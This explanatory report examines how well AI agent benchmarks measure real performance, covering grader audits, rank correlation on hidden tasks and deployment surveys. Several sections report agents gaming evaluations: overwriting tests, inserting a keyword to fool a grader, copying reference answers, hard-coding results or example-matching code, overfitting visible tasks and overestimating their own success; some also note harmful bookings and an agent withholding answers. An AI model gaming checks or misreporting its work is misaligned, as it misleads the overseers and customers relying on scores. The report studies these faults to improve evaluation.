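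An agent should usually succeed at least as often on a clean version of a task as on a messy version, provided that the grader accepts every valid solution. But a benchmark's average score can still be lower than the agent's success rate in real use, because developers remove easy requests as well as the mess. An agent that completes 46% of long professional assignments may handle 95% of an office's requests if most of those are to find a document or move a meeting.

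Benchmarks labelled "real-world" have the same problem, and the label covers very different tasks. Claude Opus 5 had the best score on both RealReplicaBench, with about 61%, and VibeLifeBench, with an average of 32.5%. VibeLifeBench has 200 tasks on subjects such as renting a home, fitness and travel, each lasting several weeks. The blogger who reports both results rightly warns against comparing them directly, and neither score can represent "real-world" performance in general.

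Starting from usage logs is better than having researchers invent the requests, but logs are biased too. They come from one company's customers and contain only requests that people thought worth giving an agent. Users who have seen an agent mishandle their accounts will probably stop giving it that work, so those requests will become rarer in the logs even though people would still like the help. LiveAgentBench's public cases may be even less typical, since people are more likely to post an impressive result or a ridiculous failure than a routine one.

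Developers could make these biases much easier to judge by reporting what they removed. Alibaba, for example, could report the share of its 1.6 million conversations that falls into each category of work, how many it dropped because they had no decidable outcome, and what those were about. It could do this without releasing the conversations. A seller could then adjust the scores to its own mix of work and see which of its requests the benchmark didn't cover.

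## Audits of automatic grading

Developers choose tasks with definite answers so they can grade them automatically, but the grading may still be wrong. Auditors look for errors by reading the grader's code, trying to pass tasks without doing them, reviewing agents' logs, and asking experts whether the finished work is good.

### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the skill the developers want to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. Violating either condition can raise or lower scores.

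| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity fails | An agent without the skill gets through (SWE-Lancer: it could overwrite the tests) | An agent with the skill can't finish (WebArena: the sites limited its requests) |
| Outcome validity fails | Wrong work passes (KernelBench: the tests missed faulty programs) | Correct work fails (OSWorld: the grader looked for page elements that had changed) |

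The researchers turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten open-source benchmarks, most of them popular with AI companies between January 2024 and March 2025. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity, so at least four had both. Eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design.

These counts include small flaws as well as large ones. WebArena's grading, for example, overestimated agents' performance by only 1.4 to 5.2 points. The size of each error matters more to leaderboard readers than the number of faulty benchmarks.

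### Faults that raised or lowered scores

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty response also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes 19 of the 50 tasks, a higher score than gpt-4o's 35.2%. Only 6% of the retail tasks have this fault.

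The 38% overestimate that Zhu and colleagues describe applies only to an agent that does nothing. A capable agent may pass the same 19 tasks by checking the ticket rules and refusing the requests, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. But gpt-4o scored below 38%, so it must have made changes it should have refused on some of the impossible tasks.

KernelBench tests whether agents can write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The grader gave each kernel random numbers and compared the output with that of a correct program. The grader varied the numbers but never the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so it passed kernels that would have failed on other inputs. Zhu and colleagues re-examined kernels from an earlier project and found that the reported success rate was 31 percentage points too high.

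Scores on OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop software, were too low. Some of its browser tasks use live websites, and the grader checks for particular elements in a page's code. Changes to the websites since the benchmark's release broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. The audit reports that this lowered the leading open-source agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. That figure is probably an upper limit, because 13 of 46 is 28%, and the agent could have lost that much only if it would otherwise have passed all 13 tasks.

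SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. It could replace each test with a check that 1 equals 1 and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Zhu and colleagues showed that this was possible, not that any agent on the leaderboard had done it.

The team used its checklist to repair another benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one kind of attack, the intruder makes the database pause and works out its contents from the delay. The grader checked the database's log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in its query, even if the database never paused. This flaw had inflated performance by about 33 points. In another attack, the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server, but agents could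 pass by contacting the server themselves. Success rates fell by 10% when the team prevented this.

Some developers have also repaired their own benchmarks. Sierra corrected many τ-bench tasks in 2026, and Terminal-Bench's maintainers fixed the tasks whose pass rates then changed sharply. Zhu and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to later versions of the benchmarks they audited.

Even after an answer key is corrected, an agent that does nothing can still pass a task whose correct result is an unchanged database. A simple safeguard from the checklist is to publish a trivial agent's score beside the others, so that readers can interpret a score of 50% knowing that an agent can get 38% by doing nothing.

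### Shortcuts and harm in the logs

Checking the grader's code won't reveal everything agents do to pass. Kapoor and colleagues therefore examined 1,634 logs from three benchmarks in their Holistic Agent Leaderboard: AssistantBench, which tests web research; SciCode, which tests scientific programming; and CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published results. They searched the logs with Docent, a language-model tool.

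In eight cases on AssistantBench, the agent found the reference answer online, either in the benchmark's published dataset or in a research paper. Some agents also did better by guessing from common patterns than by doing the required search. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, agents sometimes tried to pass the tests by writing a plausible result into their program instead of calculating it. A grader that checks only the final answer counts a task as solved even if the agent reached the right answer through a shortcut.

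Eight looked-up answers can't have changed the overall results much, but there may have been more. The researchers checked a sample of the logs that Docent had flagged, which measures how often Docent flagged logs wrongly but not how many shortcuts it missed.

The logs also contained harmful actions, such as the flight bookings with the wrong credit card, that counted the same as any other failure. Some harm might not lower a score at all if the grader checks only the answer. For example, an agent that leaked the user's card details but found the right answer would get full marks.

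Other problems made agents look worse than they were. AssistantBench instructs agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the correct answer but withheld it because it wasn't sure it had enough evidence. The benchmark required a blank response from an agent that couldn't find the answer, but the scaffold instructed the agent to write something and mark it as a failure. Some agents that tried to abstain therefore submitted an explanation, which the grader treated as an answer.

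A scaffold supplied with τ-bench gave the agent worked examples that included actual benchmark tasks, which invalidated the scaffold's results. Kapoor and colleagues learned this from the logs only after they had paid for the runs, and they excluded the scaffold from their analysis.

Some newer benchmarks include this kind of inspection from the start. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark that withholds its test data from the agent being tested and has a separate agent calculate the score. An auditing agent then searches every run for attempts to game the evaluation. The developers compared the auditing agent's findings with human judgment. They had also closed several shortcuts that a pilot study exposed.

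### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Automatic grading seems safest for software repairs, because a grader can run the program to see if it works. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source projects, and it counts a problem as solved if the agent's patch, or code change, passes a set of tests. In the project itself, a maintainer would also read the patch and decide whether to merge it into the main code.

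METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to make that decision. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the problems. The newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers weren't told which patches came from AI.

The automatic grader had passed 265 of the 296 patches. That is 56% of the 475 attempts five models would make if each tried 95 problems once. The other 31 patches had failed and served as a check on the grader. METR counted failed attempts as rejections, so the maintainers would have merged about 21% of all 475 attempts, 35 percentage points below the grader's pass rate.

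Part of this gap comes from how strict maintainers are. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, which raised the average to a little over 30% and reduced the gap to 24 points. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

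The size of the gap is less certain than METR's error bars suggest, because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure is based on only 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, which would put the adjusted gap anywhere from 17 to 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the measured gap too wide. Still, the gap is very unlikely to be just noise.

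Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, which is a very different failure for a company. METR thinks better instructions could prevent many of the quality problems. Human developers usually revise their patches after feedback, which the agents had no chance to do. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made the review easier to pass than a normal one.

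The study doesn't show whether the gap persists in the models of late 2026. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so there is little evidence of a trend in the gap.

The problems were also small, with human patches changing about 17 lines on average. METR had earlier reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks whose human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, but the reviewers were its own staff. The two studies therefore can't show how the gap changes with task size.

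Tests can reject good patches too. In an audit of coding benchmarks, OpenAI explains that developers often wrote a project's tests to check one particular change, so an agent that solves the problem another way may fail them. METR found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of the 27 problems it checked, but with so few problems the true rate could be as high as 19%. If maintainers would have accepted 19% of the failed attempts, their overall merge rate would rise by about 8 points, which would still leave most of the unadjusted gap.

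Another reason to expect automatic grades to be too optimistic is that models get a lot of practice at the kind of work that benchmarks contain. In a note on the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026) points out that AI companies can train their models on any automatically gradable task, and that they train extensively on such tasks. To avoid overestimating the models, a benchmark's developers would need to make more realistic gradable tasks than the companies do, which is hard.

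### Tasks without a checkable answer

METR has since added tasks that people have to judge. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results on these tasks and on those that can be checked automatically. For the automatically checked tasks, METR estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model's success rate falls to half. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

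One of the new tasks was to design an AI evaluation that METR's researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers scored the designs themselves and considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models are also improving at this work. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". It is hard to say how fast they are improving because there are only a few judgment tasks. Faisal adds that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

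The comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model that can finish a long programming job can also do a research job of the same length. It doesn't prove that models did worse because the answers were hard to check, since designing a useful evaluation may be harder than most of the coding tasks, even for people.

### How well model judges agree with people

Developers who use a language model as the judge usually check how often its verdicts match people's. But that percentage can be misleading. If 95% of runs are successes, a judge that passes every run will be right 95% of the time.

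Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. It is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement one would expect after shuffling all the verdicts at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For scores on a scale, researchers can make large disagreements count for more than small ones.

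Suppose two judges grade 100 runs and disagree on 20. If each passes half the runs, they would disagree on about half by chance, so alpha is about $1 - 0.20/0.50 = 0.60$. If each passes 80 runs, they would disagree on about 32% by chance, so alpha is about $1 - 0.20/0.32 = 0.38$. The judges agree 80% of the time in both cases, but chance could explain more of the agreement in the second.

The same calculation applies to graders that aren't language models. Alpha between τ-bench's grader and the paid participants' own verdicts is about −0.04, meaning they agree slightly less than they would by chance.

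On 30 industrial scenarios, a model judge had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 between people. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed this measure of agreement, suggested a minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions and 0.8 for firm ones. Only the top of the human range reaches 0.8, so part of the problem is that the work is hard to judge.

If the verdicts were pass or fail and half were passes, the model judge would disagree with people on about six of every 30 verdicts, and people would disagree with one another on three or four. The judge would make a noticeable number of extra errors, though the estimate is rough because it comes from only 30 scenarios. Alpha also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient, which raises an agent's score, or too strict, which lowers it.

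### When grading errors change the ranking

Whether an error raises or lowers a score depends partly on how good the agent is. Let $s$ be the agent's true success rate, $f_p$ the share of bad work that the grader passes, and $f_n$ the share of good work that it fails. The agent's score is then

$$S = s(1-f_n) + (1-s)f_p = f_p + s(1-f_n-f_p)$$

Suppose that a grader passes 10% of bad work and fails 20% of good work.

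| True success rate | Score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 24% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 73% |

The grader scores the weak agent too high and the other two too low, so fixing it would change all three scores even if the agents stayed the same. It still ranks the agents correctly because it makes each kind of error at the same rate for all three. But it shrinks the differences between their scores by 30%, so a tester would need about twice as many runs to detect a given difference between agents.

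The ranking of agents can change when the grader's error rates differ between them. Suppose the agent with a true success rate of 60% is compared with one that succeeds 55% of the time but uses more conventional methods, so the grader fails only 5% of its good work. The second agent scores 57% and the first still scores 52%, so the worse agent ranks higher.

METR's study suggests that models with similar test scores can differ in how useful they are. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude 4 Opus on 60, but the maintainers found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

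Even a few grading errors can change the ranking when agents' scores are close. According to research cited by Zhu and colleagues, agents had passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks with incorrect patches, and 24% of the top 50 places on its leaderboard were wrong. Some of those agents may have been only one place too high or too low, but a company that picks the top-ranked agent could still pick the wrong one.

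A tester can correct for these errors by having people grade a random sample of passes and failures. Once the two error rates are known, the true success rate is

$$s = \frac{S-f_p}{1-f_n-f_p}$$

which turns the score of 52% back into 60%. The sample has to include runs from every agent in the comparison, since error rates measured on one agent may be wrong for another.

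## Whether scores and rankings carry over to unseen tasks

Even if a grader makes no mistakes, the score covers only the tasks in the test. To find out whether a result holds for other tasks, researchers run the same agents on a second set of tasks and compare either the agents' success rates or only their rankings. The rankings often carry over when the success rates don't.

### How rank correlation works

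Suppose that five agents take a test and then attempt a set of new tasks.

| Agent | Test score | New tasks | New tasks, if every agent did 30 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% (1st) | 78% (2nd) | 48% (2nd) |
| B | 80% (2nd) | 82% (1st) | 52% (1st) |
| C | 70% (3rd) | 66% (4th) | 36% (4th) |
| D | 65% (4th) | 69% (3rd) | 39% (3rd) |
| E | 50% (5th) | 48% (5th) | 18% (5th) |

On the new tasks, A and B have swapped places, and so have C and D. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, it is

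$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $d$ is the difference between an agent's two ranks. Four of the five agents moved by one place, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\times 4}{5\times 24} = 0.8$$

In the last column every agent does 30 points worse, but the order is the same as before, so ρ is still 0.8. A company that expected agent A to succeed 85% of the time would now get 48%.

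Researchers often measure errors of this kind with $R^2$, which compares the forecasts' squared errors with those from forecasting the group's average for every agent. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as accurate as the average, and negative for worse ones. Using the test scores as forecasts gives an $R^2$ of 0.87 for the first set of new results and about −6.2 for the second.

With so few agents, a high correlation can also occur by chance. A random second ranking would give a ρ of 0.8 or more about 7% of the time (8 of the 120 possible orders).

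### The 149-team competition

In a 2025 competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment, the ranking carried over fairly well to hidden scenarios in one track and apparently not at all in the other (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026, *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*). All the entries ran on the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B. Teams in the planning track changed how the agent planned a job, and teams in the execution track changed how it carried out a fixed plan. The organisers scored entries on 11 scenarios during the competition, then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden ones.

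| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The average planning score fell by 11.3 points, slightly more than one scenario is worth. Some drop was likely because the organisers used each team's best public result, in one case the best of 31 attempts, and a score helped by luck is unlikely to be repeated.

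The correlation of −0.13 between public execution scores and hidden performance is too uncertain to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that the public scores don't predict hidden performance at all. Although 149 teams registered, the correlation is based on 13, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to +0.45. The true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive.

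The scoring was also very coarse. Each scenario was pass or fail and worth about nine points, and the 13 teams had only five different public scores between them. If a team has a 54% chance of passing each scenario, the standard deviation of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.54\times 0.46}{11}} \approx 0.15$$

or 15 points, though it would be somewhat smaller if the scenarios differed in difficulty. The public leader's fall from 72.7 to 45.5 looks dramatic, but it is the difference between passing eight scenarios and passing five.

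The hidden questions weren't very new, either. The competition report describes them as covering unseen kinds of equipment, but most of those on the published list are about the same chillers as the public questions. One public question asked for a machine's events in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart asked for those in the first week of June 2020. Changes this small probably wouldn't have destroyed a real ranking, so chance is a more likely explanation. The planning result is better evidence of what carries over, because hidden scores were lower than public scores but moderately correlated with them.

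### A proposal to rank agents by predictive validity

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) uses the competition as part of its argument for ranking agents by predictive validity instead of average score. The paper defines predictive validity as the correlation between agents' ranks on the original tasks and their ranks on new ones, and proposes three tests of it.

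| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out | The tasks, drawn at random from the same benchmark | Rank agents on half the tasks and check the order on the rest |
| Cross-subset | The type of work | Rank agents on chillers and other equipment, then check on hydraulic pumps |
| Reworded | The wording, with the same meaning | "Chiller 6" becomes "Unit-CHX-06", or the request includes irrelevant details |

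They consider the held-out test the weakest, because passing it proves little while failing it is damning. To score a single agent $c$, they suggest

$$PV(c) = \alpha\,\bar{Y}_c - \beta\,\sigma_{Y_c,\text{OOD}} - \gamma\,\text{IQR}(Y_c)$$

where $\bar{Y}_c$ is the agent's average score on the original tasks, $\sigma_{Y_c,\text{OOD}}$ is the standard deviation of its rank across the three tests, and IQR is the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its scores on individual tasks. The weights α, β and γ are still to be fitted to data.

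If α is 1, β is 2 and γ is 0, an agent that averages 80 but ranks 1st, 5th and 9th in the three tests scores $80 - 2\times 4 = 72$, because the standard deviation of its ranks is 4. An agent that averages 76 and always ranks 3rd scores 76 and overtakes it.

The formula penalises an agent that climbs on unfamiliar tasks as much as one that drops, and an agent that always comes last loses nothing for inconsistency. If each task has one pass-or-fail result, the interquartile range is 1 for an agent that passes 74% of tasks and 0 for one that passes 76%, so a small difference in pass rate could produce a large difference in the final score.

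The proposal also lists results that an experiment should find if the argument is right:

- The rank correlation between original and new tasks is below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests.
- In at least 10% of random splits, agents in the top three fall out of the top five on the new tasks.
- Agents with higher average scores also vary more across the tests, with a correlation above 0.2.
- The top ten by predictive validity and the top ten by average score have an overlap below 0.85, counted as the agents on both lists divided by the agents on either.

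Patel and colleagues promise to publish the position as refuted if a controlled experiment doesn't find these results. That commitment is unusually clear, but parts of the test are too easy to pass. Two top-ten lists that share nine agents have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, so changing one name meets the last condition. Noisy scores could also push the rank correlation below 0.85 even if the agents' true order hasn't changed. An experiment would also need to repeat the original test to measure how much the ranking changes when the tasks stay the same.

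Nobody has yet run the full experiment. The proposal calls the competition's execution result "suggestive only", but elsewhere counts it as partial support for the first condition. It also cites another industrial benchmark, on which the pass rate fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors, and from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests were as vague as a machine operator's might be. These large drops don't show whether the ranking changed, because other agents' scores might have fallen by just as much.

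### Rankings that held up when scores did not

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which aimed to make benchmarks cheaper, found much more stable rankings. It used results from eight benchmarks to test whether some of a benchmark's tasks can predict an agent's result on all of them. Ndzomga used some agents' results to choose the tasks and fit a prediction, then predicted the scores and order of the remaining agents.

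| Agents set aside | Rank correlation | $R^2$ for scores |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Those submitted later | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| All those with a particular scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth | 0.90 | 0.54 |

On Online-Mind2Web, the live web test, the rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates stayed above 0.90 for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. But $R^2$ was negative, meaning the predicted rates were less accurate than simply giving every agent the average score.

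The best selection method overall kept only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed. Tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish between agents. This rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of the benchmarks, but it failed on the eighth, SciCode, where only four tasks were in that range.

These correlations are somewhat inflated because the table reports only the best selection method for each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods, they were between 0.85 and 0.91. More importantly, the selected tasks also count towards the full score they are supposed to predict. On Online-Mind2Web the rule kept 95 of the 300 tasks, so almost a third of the full score came from the same attempts, including any lucky ones. The study shows that a shorter test can rank new agents, but it doesn't test whether the ranking would hold on new tasks.

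Rankings agree less when the second test is a different benchmark. Bandel and colleagues, cited by Patel and colleagues, found correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six varied benchmarks. At the lower end, a leaderboard for one kind of work would be a poor guide to how agents perform at another.

Two benchmarks probably agree more when their tasks are more similar. *AgentVQA* (2026) describes a test of how well models understand images in agents' work. The test's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.44 with a test of chart reading, 0.59 with a test of science questions and 0.67 with a test of general reasoning about images. But the ranking on its spatial-planning tasks had a correlation of 0.895, across 12 models, with an interactive test of similar skills.

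### Above 90 on the examples and 9.9 on hidden cases

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger fall in scores among agents that were themselves built by coding agents. Eleven of these agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on example cases but averaged 9.9 on hidden ones.

In this part of the benchmark, a coding agent receives two example cases and a written description of an agent that a customer wants, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agent can submit up to ten versions for scoring and feedback. The researchers then freeze the finished agent and run it on six hidden cases. Five coding models each attempted ten such jobs, for a total of 50 runs.

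The average hidden score over all 50 runs was 11.2, so the eleven runs with excellent example scores did no better than the rest. Choosing an agent by its example score would not have helped a customer.

In one of the eleven, for example, the job was to build an agent that analyses databases, and the coding agent wrote a 2,073-line program that never called a language model. The program looked for phrases from the two example requests and ran queries written in advance for them. It scored 96 on the examples. Of the six hidden cases, it stopped almost at once on five because it didn't recognise the request, and failed on the other because it looked for a table that wasn't there.

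Two examples are very few, and the hidden cases are designed to cover parts of the description that the examples leave out. The 9.9 therefore doesn't estimate how an ordinary agent that scores 90% on a benchmark would do on similar new tasks. A customer could still reasonably expect the agent to do everything in the description.

Another part of the benchmark allows a fairer comparison because its visible and hidden tasks came from the same pool. In this part, coding agents improved existing agents, with an average gain of 13.1 points on the visible tasks and 1.8 on the hidden ones. Some of this difference comes from picking the version with the best visible score, which favours lucky results. But Wang and colleagues found that the coding agents had also fitted their work to the visible tasks in 14 of the 25 runs.

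### Why some rankings hold and others don't

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), the newest large comparison, gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with eight attempts at each. On 21 of the tasks, it scored the finished work both on cases provided to the agent and on hidden cases. Scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases, but the models ranked in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.96).

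The contrast with the competition comes partly from how much the agents differed. The OWE-Bench models ranged from 1.1% to 54.6%, so even a rough test would put most of them in the right order. The competition teams all used the same model and could change only part of the program around it. If agents' true abilities carry over perfectly and both tests are equally noisy, the correlation to expect between their scores is about

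$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the agents' true success rates and $\sigma_e$ is that of the chance errors. With chance errors of 15 points and true differences of 5 points, the result is only 0.10. With true differences of 20 points, it is 0.64. A correlation near zero between two short tests of similar agents is therefore what one would expect even if ability carried over completely.

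Rankings also hold better when the new cases resemble the old ones. Cole and colleagues checked how well scores on the provided cases identify the best of a model's eight attempts. Across the 21 tasks, the more these scores exceeded the scores on the hidden cases, the less useful they were for choosing the best attempt (ρ = −0.81). In one task, the agent had to detect faulty bearings on machines it had no data from. Every attempt scored perfectly on the provided data, so that score couldn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

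A ranking can also change if some agents are fitted to the visible tasks more closely than others. In the five-agent example, the order stayed the same because every agent lost the same 30 points. On OWE-Bench, Gemini 4 Argon lost 35 points on the hidden cases, about twice the median loss of the other models, and dropped from fifth place to eighth. In a task about rebuilding machine parts from drawings, the model's best attempt reproduced two example parts exactly but scored 0.14 and 0.00 on two similar hidden ones.

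*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that one agent solved 43.2% of the software repair problems in SWE-bench Verified, more than twice its success rate on newer problems with the same settings. The paper suggests that developers had tuned their agents, perhaps unintentionally, to the older projects. The newer problems may also have been harder, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

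A company choosing between agents whose scores are far apart on tasks like its own can usually trust their order. It should be much more careful when the scores are close, when its work is of a different kind, or when one developer has had more opportunity to tune an agent on the test. Even when the order is reliable, the score itself is not a good forecast of how well an agent will do, and neither is the agent's own estimate. In OWE-Bench, all 14 models' estimates of how well their work would do on the hidden cases were too high, by an average of 21 points.

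### Hidden tests and real use

Benchmark developers usually choose hidden tasks for the same reasons as visible ones. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which a leading agent did well, and they warn that their results don't describe typical engineering work. Agents' scores, and even their ranking, could be different on a company's own mix of tasks.

The visible and hidden parts of a test also tend to share their tools and grader. If the grader gives extra credit for the way one agent writes its answers, that agent will rank too high in both parts. The two rankings will then agree more closely, but neither will be a better guide to which agent a customer should use.

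Patel and colleagues acknowledge that all three of their proposed tests stay within one benchmark. They have no data on whether a higher-ranked agent leads to fewer incidents or false alarms at a plant, or whether operators overrule it less often. Researchers would have to put several ranked agents to work on comparable jobs and compare their benchmark ranking with their ranking on those outcomes. Four agents would barely be enough, because a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 24.

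## Evidence from agents in use

Companies that use agents could compare benchmark scores with their own records of how the agents perform at work, but they rarely publish those records. Most of the public evidence comes from surveys of people who build agents, a few randomised trials, and studies of people trying commercial products. These studies don't compare several ranked agents on similar jobs, so they can't directly test whether benchmark rankings hold up in real use. They do show how companies limit an agent's job before relying on it, and whether the people who use it get more done.

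### What deployed agents are allowed to do

The most detailed survey is Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues' *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams. Fourteen had an agent in production, and six were running a pilot with real users. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results come from the 86 responses about systems in production or pilots, which they call deployed agents.

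In 68% of these systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It does each part by itself but can't change the plan. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. Such an agent might diagnose a software fault and propose a repair, but an engineer would carry it out.

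These limits can make an agent useful at work even if it would do badly on a long test. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes five steps without an error 77% of the time. It completes 30 steps, the limit in τ-bench, without an error only 21% of the time. A person who checks the work after five steps can correct an error before anything else depends on it. Benchmark scores don't include the cost of that person's time, which a company paying for the checking has to count.

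Of the 31 teams that answered the survey's question on evaluation methods, 23 chose human checking, 16 a model judge and 13 fixed rules. Teams could choose several methods, so the survey's best-known figure, that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", is the share of teams that used human checking at all. It doesn't show how many relied mainly on it. With so few teams, the figure also has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

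### Why most teams had no benchmark

Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no set of test tasks with expected results, whether public or their own. They judged their agents by A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring.

Public benchmarks seldom match the work that agents do in real use. Insurance and other regulated fields have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own data. A company that supplies voice agents adapts the tools and dialogue to each client, so a test made for one client would be wrong for the next. The results of an agent's decisions can also take a long time to appear. Developers can run a programming agent's code at once, but an insurer may learn of a bad decision only when it loses money or a patient's approval is late.

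Five teams built their own benchmarks. One had experts write the correct answers from scratch, and the other four adapted old test cases, logs and support tickets. Several teams followed a similar process, starting with a small set of questions and trusted answers, then collecting real users' requests and having experts review new cases before adding them. A set built this way is closer to the company's own mix of requests than a public benchmark is. But if a team mostly adds requests that its agent got wrong, the set becomes harder than the agent's daily work, and the score can fall even if the agent hasn't become worse.

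Some teams also found that a newer model could make their agent worse, because they had tuned the scaffold and instructions to the old model's behavior. They kept the old model running alongside the new one, and treated a new model's higher leaderboard rank only as a reason to test it.

Pan and colleagues deliberately left out failed projects because they wanted to learn how successful teams work. Without failed projects for comparison, it is impossible to tell which practices led to success. If 68% of failed projects had also limited their agents to ten steps, the limit would have made no difference to whether a project survived. Failures may well outnumber successes. Lorica (2026) reports in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* that only 12% of trial AI projects at the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie had gone into wide use.

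The sample also leaned towards the researchers' own contacts and people who attended agent events linked to the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The strongest models these teams named were from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, so teams may let today's agents work for longer than the study found.

### METR's trials with software developers

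Researchers can test whether AI helps the person using it by comparing people's work with and without it. METR, the nonprofit that had maintainers review agents' patches, ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025).

Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They listed the tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. If they could, they were free to choose any tool or none. Most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured

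$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

with an adjustment for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. The result was +19%, meaning that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. This is a good reason to distrust companies' reports of time saved when those reports are based on staff estimates.

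A model that can do many tasks may still slow people down, because they also spend time on its failures. Suppose a task takes $T$ minutes by hand, and that instructing the agent and checking its work takes $c$ minutes. If the work is usable with probability $p$, and the person otherwise starts again by hand, the expected time is

$$c + (1-p)T$$

The agent saves time only if its success rate $p$ is greater than $c/T$, where $c$ is the time spent instructing it and checking its work, and $T$ is the time the task takes by hand. For a two-hour task with an hour of instructing and checking, it has to succeed more than half the time. At a 44% success rate, the task would take about 127 minutes on average, seven more than by hand. If instructing and checking took only half an hour, the same agent would save an average of 23 minutes.

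Developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, though these were mostly for parts of a task. They also knew their projects very well, which kept $T$ low, and many said the AI lacked knowledge they had never written down. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including these, but the trial was too small to measure each one's effect. They say AI could still save time on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

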